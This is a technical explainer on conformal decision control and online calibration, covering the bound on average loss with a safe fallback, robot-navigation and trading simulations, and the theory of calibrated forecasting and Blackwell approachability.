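Step 1 assumes that at least K rounds came before the drop. This is true if λ starts no lower than the safe λ minus η, because it then needs at least K updates to fall below the floor. Lekeufack and colleagues explain that even if λ starts lower, the excess still shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

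Putting the floor in place of the last λ in the equality gives the bound:

average loss ≤ ε + ((first λ − safe λ)/η + K)/T.

The worked case has a safe λ of 0, K = 1 and T = 1,000. The allowance in the large brackets is then 0.5/0.1 + 1 = 6, so the average loss is at most 0.1 + 6/1,000 = 0.106.

If the robot in the square starts at λ = 1.9 with a step size of 0.1 and K = 1, its allowance for extra breaches is exactly 20, the figure assumed earlier. At λ = 1.9 it keeps a margin of 1.1 metres. With a target of 0.05, each breach widens the margin by 9.5 centimetres, and each crossing without a breach narrows it by half a centimetre.

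### Why the condition has to cover every window

Lekeufack and colleagues state their definition only for rounds 1 to K. Their proof applies it to the K rounds before the supposed drop, which could come at any time, so the proof needs the stronger reading given above. When Overman and Bayati (2026) reproduce the proof in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, they state the condition for every window of K rounds.

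The difference matters because both the family of decision rules and the environment can change from round to round. For example, a robot might be able to wait safely at the kerb on its first crossing, but then have to wait in the road because roadworks have closed the kerb. With K = 1, this robot satisfies the condition as worded in 2023. If it breaches the clearance in every round from the second onwards, its average loss after 1,000 rounds is 0.999. The controller lowers λ after each breach, but no setting is safe any more, and λ falls without limit.

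### Machines that cannot stop at once

The earlier proofs for prediction sets require K = 1, which is natural because a forecaster can output the full set at any moment. Lekeufack and colleagues allow a larger K because a robot has momentum, so even the most cautious planner may be unable to change its path within one time step. The condition must hold from any starting state, including one in which the robot enters the window at full speed.

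K usually has to be longer than the braking time. Suppose that a round lasts a tenth of a second and that the robot needs five rounds to stop, may have a loss of 1 in each of them, and has no loss once it is standing still. The average loss over those five rounds could be 1, so the window needs another 45 rounds without loss to bring the average down to a target of 0.1, which makes K = 50. With the other numbers unchanged, the allowance rises from 6 to 55. The bound is then 0.155 after 1,000 rounds and 0.1055 after 10,000 rounds, or about 17 minutes.

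The theorem's bound is looser than it needs to be for this robot. The loss that first takes λ to 0 or below leaves it at −0.09 or higher, and five more losses during braking lower it by another 0.45. So λ stays above −0.54, and by the equality the excess loss stays below (0.5 + 0.54)/0.1 = 10.4. The general bound is larger because it uses only the average over the window and must hold for machines whose losses fall anywhere in that window.

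### The step size in the bound

The ratio (first λ − safe λ)/η counts the steps of size η between the starting point and safety. A small step size makes the journey long, and the system can go on suffering losses until λ arrives. The worked case with other step sizes, still with K = 1 and T = 1,000, looks like this:

| Step size η | Allowance | Bound on the average loss | Change in λ after a loss of 1 |
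|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 501 | 0.601 | −0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.151 | −0.009 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.106 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.1015 | −0.9 |

Overman and Bayati conclude that no analysis can improve the term (first λ − safe λ)/(ηT) for this update by more than a constant factor. They construct a case with one situation and two actions, a safe one and one that always causes a loss of 1. The controller picks the harmful action until λ has moved from its first value to the safe value. Gibbs and Candès similarly call ACI's bound approximately tight just after the start.

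The worked case shows that the bound has little slack. Suppose an opponent causes a loss of 1 whenever λ is above 0. It causes a loss in each of the first six rounds, which takes λ from 0.5 to −0.04. Five rounds at the safe setting then raise λ to 0.01, and the opponent causes another loss. From then on it can cause one loss in every ten rounds. After 1,000 rounds it has caused 105 losses, and the bound allows 106.

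The largest available step size gives the best bound. With η = 100, however, one clean crossing at λ = 0.5 would raise λ to 10.5, far beyond the value of 3 at which the robot's margin disappears. The next breach would lower λ by 90 and keep the robot at the kerb for several rounds. This controller's allowance is only 1.005, but it does little more than alternate between doing nothing and driving without any margin, much like the robot with the timetable. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step size as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. They chose 0.005 because λ then moved fairly smoothly and still followed the shifts in their data, whereas steps that were too small behaved much like a fixed setting.

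Starting λ lower also reduces the allowance. If λ starts at its safe value, only K remains. But the start is then slow, because λ rises by at most ηε per round. In the worked case ηε is 0.01, so λ takes 50 rounds without loss to climb from 0 to 0.5.

### One number and many possible actions

A single λ may seem too crude to steer a system that chooses among thousands of paths. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest using it as a limit on predicted loss. One model predicts how useful each action would be, and another predicts its loss. The decision rule then picks the action with the highest predicted utility among those with a predicted loss of at most λ. Suppose the robot has four options:

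| Path | Predicted utility | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the kerb | 0 | 0 |
| Around the edge of the square | 5 | 0.15 |
| Between two groups | 8 | 0.40 |
| Straight through the crowd | 10 | 0.70 |

With the values of λ from the trace (0.50, 0.51 and 0.42), the robot drives between the groups in all three rounds. After the third update λ is 0.38, and if the options stay the same, the robot goes around the edge. The options and the two models can change completely from one round to the next.

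The limit applies to predicted losses, which may be wrong. If the model understates every loss by a factor of ten, the real losses are too high and the controller keeps lowering λ until the choices are cautious enough. The proof requires the decision rule only to take the safe action whenever λ is at or below the safe λ, whatever the models predict. Without this override, a dangerous path with a predicted loss of 0 would still qualify at λ = 0.

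Overman and Bayati index the actions differently, by choosing the one with the highest value of utility − w × penalty, where w is the control variable and a larger w means more caution. The fallback has no penalty, and every other action has a positive one. An action beats the fallback only if its advantage in utility is greater than w times its penalty. With finitely many situations and actions, the ratio of advantage to penalty has a maximum, and once w reaches it the system always chooses the fallback. Eventual safety therefore holds with K = 1 if the fallback causes no loss. If the predicted losses in the table serve as penalties, the ratios are 33.3 for the edge, 20 for the gap between the groups and 14.3 for the straight path. The robot drives straight through at w = 0, between the groups at w = 10 and around the edge at w = 20, and it stays at the kerb from w = 33.3 upwards.

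Neither construction guarantees any utility. If the loss model ranks paths no better than chance, the controller can meet the target only by keeping the robot at the kerb much of the time. If the utility model is wrong, the robot may take harmless paths that lead nowhere. A family in which every setting leaves the robot at the kerb satisfies all the theorem's conditions. In the worked case, λ would then rise by 0.01 every round with no effect on what the robot does.

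## What the simulations of robots, factories and trading showed

The theorem does not guarantee that a system steered by the controller will still do its job, so only trials can show whether it does. Lekeufack and colleagues ran three, all in simulation: a robot crossing a busy part of a university campus, a robot picking items off a conveyor belt, and a program trading a stock.

The theorem holds whenever its conditions do, so simulations can't confirm it. If a run broke the bound, that would mean that the code had a bug or a condition had failed, for example because the fallback was not safe. The simulations are more useful for learning about what the proof doesn't cover, especially how much work gets done and whether a low average loss means little harm.

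### A robot among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues added a virtual robot to nexus_4, a crowded video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead videos of people and vehicles on the Stanford campus. The robot had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal. At each step, a learned model forecast where the pedestrians would walk, and a planner picked the path that minimized the distance to the goal minus a weight times the distance to the nearest forecast pedestrian. This weight was the control variable, so a larger value meant more caution in this experiment.

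The loss is the negative of the distance to the nearest real pedestrian, and the target is an average distance of at least 2 metres. The controller therefore raises the weight when someone is closer than 2 metres and lowers it otherwise. For comparison, an aggressive planner gave no weight to people, and a conservative one gave them a fixed, heavy weight. A third comparison planner used ACI to draw prediction sets around the forecasts, with a target miss rate of 1 per cent, and steered around the sets.

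| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (s) | Average distance (m) | Closest approach (m) | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | – | 8.6 | 4.06 | 0.16 | yes |
| ACI sets | 0 | 27.2 | 5.20 | 0.08 | yes |
| ACI sets | 0.01 | 26.7 | 4.58 | 0.80 | yes |
| ACI sets | 0.1 | 24.7 | 4.77 | 0.79 | yes |
| Controller | 50 | 20.0 | 3.30 | 0.61 | yes |
| Controller | 100 | 17.4 | 3.79 | 1.14 | no |
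| Controller | 500 | 17.3 | 3.99 | 1.12 | no |
| Controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | 3.60 | 1.27 | no |
| Conservative | – | never arrived | 6.29 | 2.27 | no |

The controller was faster than the ACI planner because it ignores forecasting errors that don't affect the robot. If the model misplaces a pedestrian on the far side of the scene, the distance to the nearest person is unchanged, and so is the loss. ACI counts the same error as a miss and enlarges its sets. With a 1 per cent target, it takes 99 hits to offset one miss, and the robot has to stop whenever the sets become infinite. About ten seconds into the video, errors about a distant pedestrian who was not in its path blocked the ACI robot in this way.

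The comparison is not quite even, though, because a 1 per cent miss rate is a strict target and the controller's 2-metre average imposes no comparable requirement. A looser miss rate would have given smaller sets and probably a quicker crossing.

The table also shows that average distance, the guaranteed quantity, did not separate safe runs from unsafe ones. Every planner kept an average distance well above 2 metres, including the aggressive one, which collided. The ACI robots all collided, although they kept a larger average distance than any of the controller's robots. Only the closest approach separated the two groups, because the runs that count as collisions came within 0.80 metres of someone and the rest stayed at least 1.12 metres away.

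Average clearance over time is a poor measure of collisions because contact is brief. At the video's 30 frames a second, a 17.4-second crossing has 522 frames. Ten frames in contact with a pedestrian would lower an average clearance of 3.8 metres by only about 7 centimetres. A loss that records each breach of a minimum clearance, like the one for the robot in the square, would have been closer to what people care about.

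The target was so easy to meet that it hardly constrained the robot. In every controller run the nearest person was more than 2 metres away at least three quarters of the time, so the update lowered the weight for most of the run. Applied as written, the update would push the weight below zero, where the planner is rewarded for approaching people. A floor at zero prevents this and leaves the bound intact, since it only makes the robot more cautious. Whether the robot avoided collisions depended on how fast the weight rose when someone came near. That speed depends on the step size, and a step size of 50 was too small, although the theorem covers 50 as well as 1,000.

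The ACI robot sometimes collided with pedestrians because its sets grew too slowly for it to swerve in time. At other times the sets grew so large that they left no path, and pedestrians walked into the robot as it stood still. The pedestrians' movements came from a recording, so they couldn't step aside for the virtual robot as most people would. The experiment therefore probably overstates the danger of standing still, but it does show that a stationary robot is safe only if other people avoid it.

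All these results come from one scene with one start and one goal, and each row of the table describes a single crossing. They show that the controller can work, but they are little evidence of how often a robot with a step size of 100 would collide elsewhere.

### A conveyor belt and a trading program

In the factory simulation the control variable is the speed of the belt, λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. The number of items the robot tries to grasp in a round is random, with an average of 10√λ, and each grasp fails with probability 0.2λ. The loss is the share of grasps that fail, and the target is 5 per cent. The controller is not given these formulas. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, its average failure rate never rose above 5 per cent, and it did as well as an oracle that was given the formulas and set the speed to hit the target exactly.

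The formulas also imply that meeting the target reduces the number of successful grasps. A failure rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a speed of 0.25, at which the robot attempts 5 grasps per round and succeeds in 4.75. At full speed it would attempt 10 and succeed in 8, a failure rate of 20 per cent.

Lekeufack and colleagues also ran two bandit algorithms, which try different settings and learn which work best. One was set to maximise successful grasps, with no limit on failures, and it exceeded the failure target. The other was set to minimise the failure rate, but it learned so slowly that it exceeded the target too.

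The trading program decides every hour whether to buy a stock, bet against it or do nothing. It receives a forecast of the next hour's return and draws an interval around it, which narrows as λ rises. It trades only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated five years of trading 100 times. The simulated returns had a drift of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, roughly the historical figures for the S&P 500. They used a good predictor, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with the true returns, and a bad one, with a correlation of −0.05.

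The controller kept losses to the limit of 25 per cent a year with both predictors. With the good one, its returns were second only to those of a greedy strategy that traded on every forecast and broke the limit. With the bad one, it did not have the best returns either. A version that used ACI with a 90 per cent coverage target lost much less than the limit allowed and gave up potential gains.

The limit is stricter than it sounds because the loss adds up the losing hours and ignores the winning ones. At this volatility, someone who holds the stock loses about 0.19 per cent in an average hour if gains count as zero. That adds up to about 330 per cent over the 1,764 trading hours in a year, even though the stock is expected to rise by 8 per cent. An earlier version of the paper by Lekeufack and colleagues accordingly plots cumulative losses on a scale that runs to 1,500 per cent over five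 years. To stay within 25 per cent a year, a program whose forecasts are no better than chance can trade in only about one hour in thirteen.

Both simulations draw their data from distributions that never change. A belt fixed at a speed of 0.25 would have met the factory target, and calibration on exchangeable data could have found that speed. The two experiments therefore show that the controller can find a good setting quickly enough to be useful without knowing the distribution, but they do not test the worst-case guarantee for arbitrary sequences. Such a test would need something like a stock that tends to fall just after the program buys it.

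### Later tests on robots

Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, combined the controller with control barrier functions. A control barrier function gives each state a number that is positive when the state is safe, and the robot may take only actions that keep this number from falling too fast as it nears zero. To check an action, the robot has to predict how the people around it are moving. Huriot and Sibai add λ to the constraint, so a larger λ loosens it. Their loss measures how much looser the constraint was than it would have been with perfect predictions and no λ, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. A negative target is therefore meant to keep the constraint stricter than necessary on average.

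The method is meant for many robots that don't communicate, but the tests used one virtual robot among the recorded pedestrians of the Stanford dataset. In one scene the results were as follows:

| Target loss | Average loss | Frames in collision | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 | 19.2 |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 | 19.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 | 18.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 | 14.6 |

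The average loss was close to the target every time. The number of frames in collision followed the target only loosely, with four at a target of 0 and none at the looser target of 0.2. Huriot and Sibai state that their approach does not guarantee collision avoidance. Without any adaptation, the robot spent 14 frames in collision, and 13 even when it was given the pedestrians' true movements. The remaining collisions happened because the robot could not follow its commanded velocity exactly, which a loss built to measure prediction errors does not measure.

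A loss that only counts misses similarly ignores how serious each miss is. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that ACI makes the same correction after a near-miss as after a catastrophe, and they make the correction larger when the damage is greater.

Two recent projects included tests on physical robots. In simulation, Guo and colleagues confirmed the problem with infinite sets. With eight pedestrians walking in all directions, a planner using ACI reached its goal in 20 per cent of trials, while one using their proportional and integral update reached it in every trial. But they ran only ten trials per setting. Their full system collided in 10 per cent of trials in the main comparison and in 20 per cent when they tested the same setting again for another purpose. Even if no collisions occur in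 ten trials, the true collision rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Their guarantee is also weaker than a bound at the target, because it adds the share of rounds in which the robot loses track of a pedestrian or finds no action that passes its safety check. The published results do not give that share. Their runs on the four-legged robot show that the computation is fast enough, but they do not report how often that robot collided.

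Li, Guo and Li (2026) ran a much larger simulation in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, with 1,250 crossings per condition among 20 pedestrians. They trained a navigation policy that uses elliptical prediction sets, which an adaptive update resizes as the robot moves. The collision rate was 2.2 per cent in crowds like those in training. It rose to between 13 and 24 per cent when the pedestrians crossed the robot's route in streams, merged into a narrow space or sped up. The earlier system of Yao and colleagues did worse, with 20 to 30 per cent.

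The sets were supposed to cover 90 per cent of outcomes, but in the crossing and merging crowds the ellipses covered between 79 and 88 per cent on average. At one moment in the crossing crowd, the older circular sets covered only 52 per cent. Li and colleagues cap the size of the sets used for navigation, which removes the condition the proof depends on, so these results don't contradict the theory. The cap may well be sensible, since infinite sets often leave a robot stuck. They too ran the policy on a physical robot and provide a video rather than measurements.

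### Real outputs in a drifting order

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested the ACI update on the outputs of real language models. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. In each round the method sets a threshold that the next score should exceed only 10 per cent of the time. To produce drift, they presented the prompts in four blocks, sorted by how toxic the prompts themselves were. In the mildest block 90 per cent of the scores were below 0.004, and in the most toxic block 90 per cent were below 0.583.

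A threshold calibrated once at the start failed in 13.3 per cent of rounds overall and in 14.4 per cent of the 150 rounds after each change of block. Every method that kept adjusting met the target. This is fair evidence that a fixed threshold is inadequate under this much drift and that adjusting it with feedback corrects the problem, although the researchers, not users, chose the order of the prompts.

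The result can't show which adaptive method is best, because Opoku and Banahene prove that the same long-run bound holds for any weighting of past data, even a poor one. They therefore also compare failures just after a shift, failures in the worst stretch of 120 rounds, and how high the thresholds are. On these measures, their elaborate weighting was about as good as a simple window of recent data.

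In their test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, every method met the target, but the model would have answered almost nothing. It was so often confidently wrong that the threshold stayed close to its maximum in every subject area. A high threshold is the signal to withhold the answer or ask for review, and every method gave that signal on at least 99.9 per cent of the questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) calibrates error margins for a position estimate once, on 481 samples from seven earlier runs, and acknowledges that the data are not exchangeable. On a new flight, the margins contained the error in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. No theorem guaranteed this result, which makes it more informative than a measurement that had to meet its target. But neighbouring samples from one flight are very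 similar, so the result is closer to one successful trial than to 790.

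## Why an adversary cannot break the long-run bound

None of these tests involved an opponent trying to raise the average loss, but the long-run bound covers that case too. For the procedure in the summation proof, the bound holds because the excess loss is proportional to how far λ has fallen, and a safe fallback keeps λ from falling far. The proof doesn't show what else a system can guarantee against an opponent, or whether the system needs the fallback. Older work on probability forecasts and repeated games helps answer both questions.

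### Calibrated forecasts

A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is *calibrated* if, for each probability used, the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast is about equal to it. For example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent.

The *calibration error* measures departures from this. It is the sum, over all forecast values, of the absolute difference between the number of rainy days and the number that the forecasts implied. If it rains on 36 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30 per cent, those days contribute 6 to the total. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if the total, divided by the number of days, tends to zero.

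Long-run coverage is a looser requirement of the same kind. A procedure with a 95 per cent target in effect forecasts every day that its set will contain the outcome with probability 0.95. Long-run coverage requires only that this single number match the overall fraction of days on which the set contains the outcome.

Calibrated forecasts need not be informative. Suppose that it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who predicts a 100 per cent chance of rain each day in the first half and 0 per cent in the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who predicts 50 per cent every day (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024, *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*).

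### Rain that contradicts the forecast

Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities of rain will be calibrated with high probability. In 1985 Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster who doesn't know those probabilities can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple sequence that defeats any such forecaster, in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50 per cent.

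Rain then follows every forecast of 40 per cent, and a dry day follows every forecast of 60 per cent. For each forecast value, the share of rainy days is either 100 per cent or 0, at least 50 points from the forecast. The calibration error is therefore at least half the number of days.

This can happen even if the weather does not react to the forecasts. A deterministic forecaster makes the same forecasts from the same past data, so anyone who knows its rule can work out the whole contrary sequence before the first day.

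### One forecaster for all weather

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can be calibrated on every sequence, provided the opponent settles the weather before seeing the day's actual forecast. The opponent may still know the past and the probability of each forecast. Their paper appeared in 1998, seven years after the technical report. Hart (2023) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals had turned it down without review because the result "cannot be true".

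A short proof that Hart found in 1995 treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day the forecaster can calculate the probability of rain given the history so far, round it to the nearest multiple of 10 per cent and announce it. A forecast of 70 per cent then means that the true probability was between 65 and 75 per cent. Over many such days, the law of large numbers brings the share of rainy days to within, say, 5 points of that range, and so to within 10 points of the forecast.

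So for every rainmaker there is a forecaster who does well. The guarantee requires a single forecaster who does well against every rainmaker, which does not follow in general. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that it does follow in a game where both players have finitely many options and may choose among them at random.

The minimax theorem can fail if the players have infinitely many choices or cannot randomise. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins. A player who knows the other's number can always beat it, but no number beats all the others. Or suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins when the sides match. The first player can match any choice known in advance, but neither heads nor tails matches every choice. Hart's forecaster picks from a finite list of values, may randomise and plays for a fixed number of days,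 so the theorem applies.

With N forecast values and T days, the expected calibration error per day is at most 1/(2N) from rounding plus ½√(N/T) from chance. At T = N³ the two terms are equal and sum to 1/N, so the bound is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and one percentage point after a million.

The minimax argument proves that such a forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute the forecasts. Foster and Hart describe an explicit method, *forecast-hedging*, which chooses today's forecast so that today's error tends to offset earlier ones. Suppose it has rained on three more days than the 40 per cent forecasts implied, and on two fewer than the 50 per cent forecasts implied. The forecaster now announces 40 per cent with probability 0.4 and 50 per cent with probability 0.6.

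The squares of the two discrepancies add up to 9 + 4 = 13. Rain raises this sum to 13.53 on average, and a dry day raises it to 13.45, so the opponent gains little either way. If the forecaster simply announced 40 per cent, rain would raise the sum to 16.96, and if they announced 50 per cent, a dry day would raise it to 15.25.

Foster and Hart remark that "forecasting" is a misnomer for this method, because it does not predict tomorrow's outcome. They suggest "backcasting", because it only repairs the track record.

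### Why the controller needs no randomness

The conformal controller also corrects for its past errors, but it is deterministic, so an opponent can predict its next setting. The long-run bound still holds, partly because the controller has only one frequency to control.

A rain forecaster with an equally modest aim, matching its average forecast to the overall share of rainy days, needs no randomness either. It announces 100 per cent whenever the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of its forecasts, and 0 otherwise. The excess cannot grow on a day with a forecast of 100 per cent or shrink on a day with a forecast of 0, so it always stays between 0 and 1 day. After T days, the average forecast and the share of rainy days therefore differ by at most 1/T. If the weather is the opposite of every forecast, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 per cent and are completely wrong every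 day, but the average forecast and the share of rainy days both come to 50 per cent.

The extreme forecasts work like the controller's safe fallback, because each either moves the total in a known direction or leaves it unchanged, whatever the weather does. A calibrated forecaster has no such fallback, since its discrepancies must stay small at every forecast value separately. An opponent who can see that today's forecast will be 40 per cent can choose the weather that makes the discrepancy at 40 per cent worse. Knowing that the robot will stay at the kerb doesn't help the opponent, because the robot has no loss there whatever the pedestrians do.

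Randomness does help when no action is safe. Suppose a robot has to leave a building by one of two doors, and an opponent blocks one of them each time. The robot's loss is 1 if it chooses the blocked door and 0 otherwise. If the robot is deterministic, the opponent can predict its choice and block that door every time, so the average loss is 1. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin after the opponent has chosen which door to block, the expected loss is 0.5. The robot can then meet a target of 0.5 in the long run with probability one, though not on every sequence of coin tosses.

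### How fast the errors can shrink

The controller's excess loss never exceeds a constant, which was 6 in the worked case. A calibrated forecaster cannot do as well.

For the classical calibration error, Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total error below a constant times T^(2/3), and nobody improved on that exponent for more than two decades. If a fair coin toss decides the weather, every forecaster has a total error of at least order √T. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to order T^0.528 in 2021. Dagan and colleagues then raised it slightly, to order T^0.54389, and proved the first upper bound with an exponent below 2/3.

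They did this by relating calibration to a board game. One player points to an empty square in a row, and the other puts a plus or a minus there. The second player may also erase minuses to the left of that square and pluses to the right. The first player wants as many signs as possible to survive. Each square stands for a narrow range of probabilities, and a plus in it means it has rained too often after that forecast.

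The rule for erasing signs reflects how a forecaster can repair an old discrepancy. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 40 per cent, and today's true probability of rain is 30 per cent, which Hart's argument allows the forecaster to know. The forecaster can reduce the old excess, on average, by announcing 40 per cent today. Dagan and colleagues showed that on a board of n squares, over n rounds, the second player can keep the number of remaining signs to at most order n^(1−c) for some small positive c. This is enough to bring the exponent for calibration below 2/3.

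Dagan and colleagues did not say how far below 2/3 the exponent could go. Dai and Fishelson (2026) give the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Over a million days, ignoring constants, this lowers the total error from 10,000 to about 9,500. The proof by Dagan and colleagues also relied on the minimax theorem, so it gave no efficient method. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) gives a forecaster with an exponent below 2/3 that runs in about $T^{3.5}$ computation steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

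Deterministic forecasters fail under the classical calibration error partly because it treats forecasts of 69.9 and 70 per cent as unrelated. *Smooth calibration error* pools nearby forecasts, so deterministic forecasters can succeed. Suppose an adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeps it dry otherwise, and the forecaster alternates between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. It rains after every forecast of 49.9 and never after 50.1, so the classical error is very large. The smooth error is small because it pools the two values, and it rains on half of the days with a forecast of about 50 per cent.

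In 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described a deterministic forecaster whose forecasts have a total distance of at most 2√T + 1 from a perfectly calibrated series. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that no forecaster can improve on the order √T. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra developed some of the ideas for the proof under their guidance. An adversary who chooses the weather by tossing a fair coin does not force an error this large, because the forecaster can correct past discrepancies with slightly biased forecasts that add little error.

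Ji and Gu's adversary makes such repairs harder by raising the chance of rain as the excess of rain so far grows. In a game of 900 days, an excess of 5 days makes the chance of rain 62.5 per cent. To bring the excess down, the forecaster has to announce a chance higher than that, and these exaggerated forecasts are themselves badly calibrated. If the excess reaches 10 days, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, so no forecast can reduce the excess.

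| Requirement | Can a deterministic procedure meet it? | Growth of the total error over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss at or below a target, with a safe fallback | yes | at most a constant |
| Calibration with nearby forecasts pooled | yes | √T |
| Calibration at every forecast value separately | no | between T^0.54389 and T^0.662942288 |

### Low regret without coverage

ACI's coverage guarantee does not follow from low regret, even though ACI is a form of gradient descent, a standard method for keeping regret low. The forecaster in the earlier example from Ramalingam and colleagues had low regret, yet its discs were always slightly too small. The *pinball loss*, the usual loss for prediction sets, gives exact figures for that example and extends it to other targets.

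Let q be the target coverage. The pinball loss is q times the shortfall when the threshold is below the score, and (1 − q) times the surplus when it is above. With q = 0.5 and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 against scores of 0.5 and 1, the forecaster's loss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per round. The best fixed threshold (any value from 0.5 to 1) has an average loss of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the regret over 1,000 rounds is −75. Ramalingam and colleagues omit the factor of one half and give the losses as 0.1 and 0.25, which does not affect the comparison.

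The example also works at a more realistic target of 90 per cent, if the forecaster's thresholds are only 0.02 too small. The forecaster's loss is then 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 per round. The best fixed threshold is 1, which is 0.5 too large in half of the rounds, so its average loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 per round. The forecaster again has a lower loss than every fixed threshold but never covers the outcome.

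This is possible because the forecaster's thresholds move with the scores, unlike the best fixed threshold. If the scores are i.i.d. and the forecaster has no advance information about the next one, its thresholds cannot follow them. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret then implies approximately correct coverage, as long as the distribution of scores is reasonably smooth.

However, i.i.d. data are not enough if the forecaster has useful information. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each case is of type A, with a score of 0.5, or type B, with a score of 1, and that the forecaster can see the type. It can choose 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, with the same result as before. The example therefore needs no adversary. (A stricter measure, swap regret, rules it out under smoothness conditions by comparing thresholds separately within each group of rounds that used the same one.)

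### Gradient equilibrium

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a different goal, which does imply coverage. A sequence of settings is in *gradient equilibrium* if the average gradient of the losses tends to zero, where each round's gradient is taken at the setting used in that round. The gradient is the slope of the loss, so its sign shows whether a slightly larger setting would have increased or reduced the loss.

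For the pinball loss, the gradient is −q in a round where the set misses the outcome and 1 − q in a round where it covers it. If the share of covered rounds is c, the average gradient is

c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q.

The average gradient tends to zero exactly when coverage tends to the target. In the example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, coverage is zero and the gradient is −0.5 in every round, so the average stays at −0.5 and the forecaster does not approach equilibrium.

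Other losses lead to other guarantees. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the prediction minus the outcome, so gradient equilibrium means that the average prediction matches the average outcome. The forecaster who used only 0 and 100 per cent had the same modest aim.

Gradient equilibrium and low regret are separate goals. The simplest example is a loss of |θ| in every round, where θ is the setting. The best fixed setting is 0, and the gradient is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative.

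- If the settings are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the average loss after 1,000 rounds is about 0.0075 and keeps shrinking, so regret is low. But every gradient is 1, and so is their average.
- If the settings alternate between 1 and −1, the gradients cancel and their average is at most 1/T in size. But the loss is 1 in every round, and the regret grows by 1 each time.

The standard step sizes for gradient descent also differ between the two goals. A constant step size suits gradient equilibrium, but low regret usually requires one that shrinks over time or depends on the number of rounds.

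Gradient equilibrium extends the summation argument to problems such as removing bias from predictions or rating chess players, where the errors that must cancel are gradients. The controller is not quite an instance of gradient equilibrium, because it only has to prevent errors in one direction.

### Blackwell approachability

A much older theory, from David Blackwell's work in 1956, does cover one-sided targets. He studied repeated games in which each round gives the player a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. The player wants the average vector to get closer and closer to a chosen target set, whatever the opponent does. If the player has a strategy that ensures this, the set is *approachable*.

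Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a small example. The player and the opponent each pick a number between 0 and 1, called x and y, and the target is the set of pairs in which x and y are equal. A player who knew y could match it, but no single x matches every y. When the game repeats, the player can copy the opponent's previous move. Their totals then never differ by more than 1, so after T rounds their averages differ by at most 1/T.

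Blackwell's theorem applies to any target set that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it has no holes or dents). Such a set is approachable exactly when the player could reach it on average against any opponent whose strategy was known in advance. As in Hart's proof, having an answer to each known opponent is enough to guarantee a single strategy that works against all of them, but here that strategy adapts during play and succeeds only in the long run.

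Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, use the theorem to prove in ten lines that calibrated forecasters exist. They use a vector with one entry for each forecast value, which records the discrepancy between that forecast and the outcomes. The target is the set of vectors whose entries have a small total size. If the probability of rain is known, the forecaster can announce the nearest available value, which puts the expected vector in the target set. By the theorem, the target is therefore approachable.

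Blackwell's condition has an equivalent form that fits the controller better. For every direction in which the average could leave the target set, the player must have an action that does not push it out in that direction, whatever the opponent does. The controller's vector has one entry, the loss minus ε, and its target set is all numbers at or below zero. The average can leave this set only by rising, so the condition requires an action whose loss is at most ε whatever the opponent does, which is eventual safety with K = 1.

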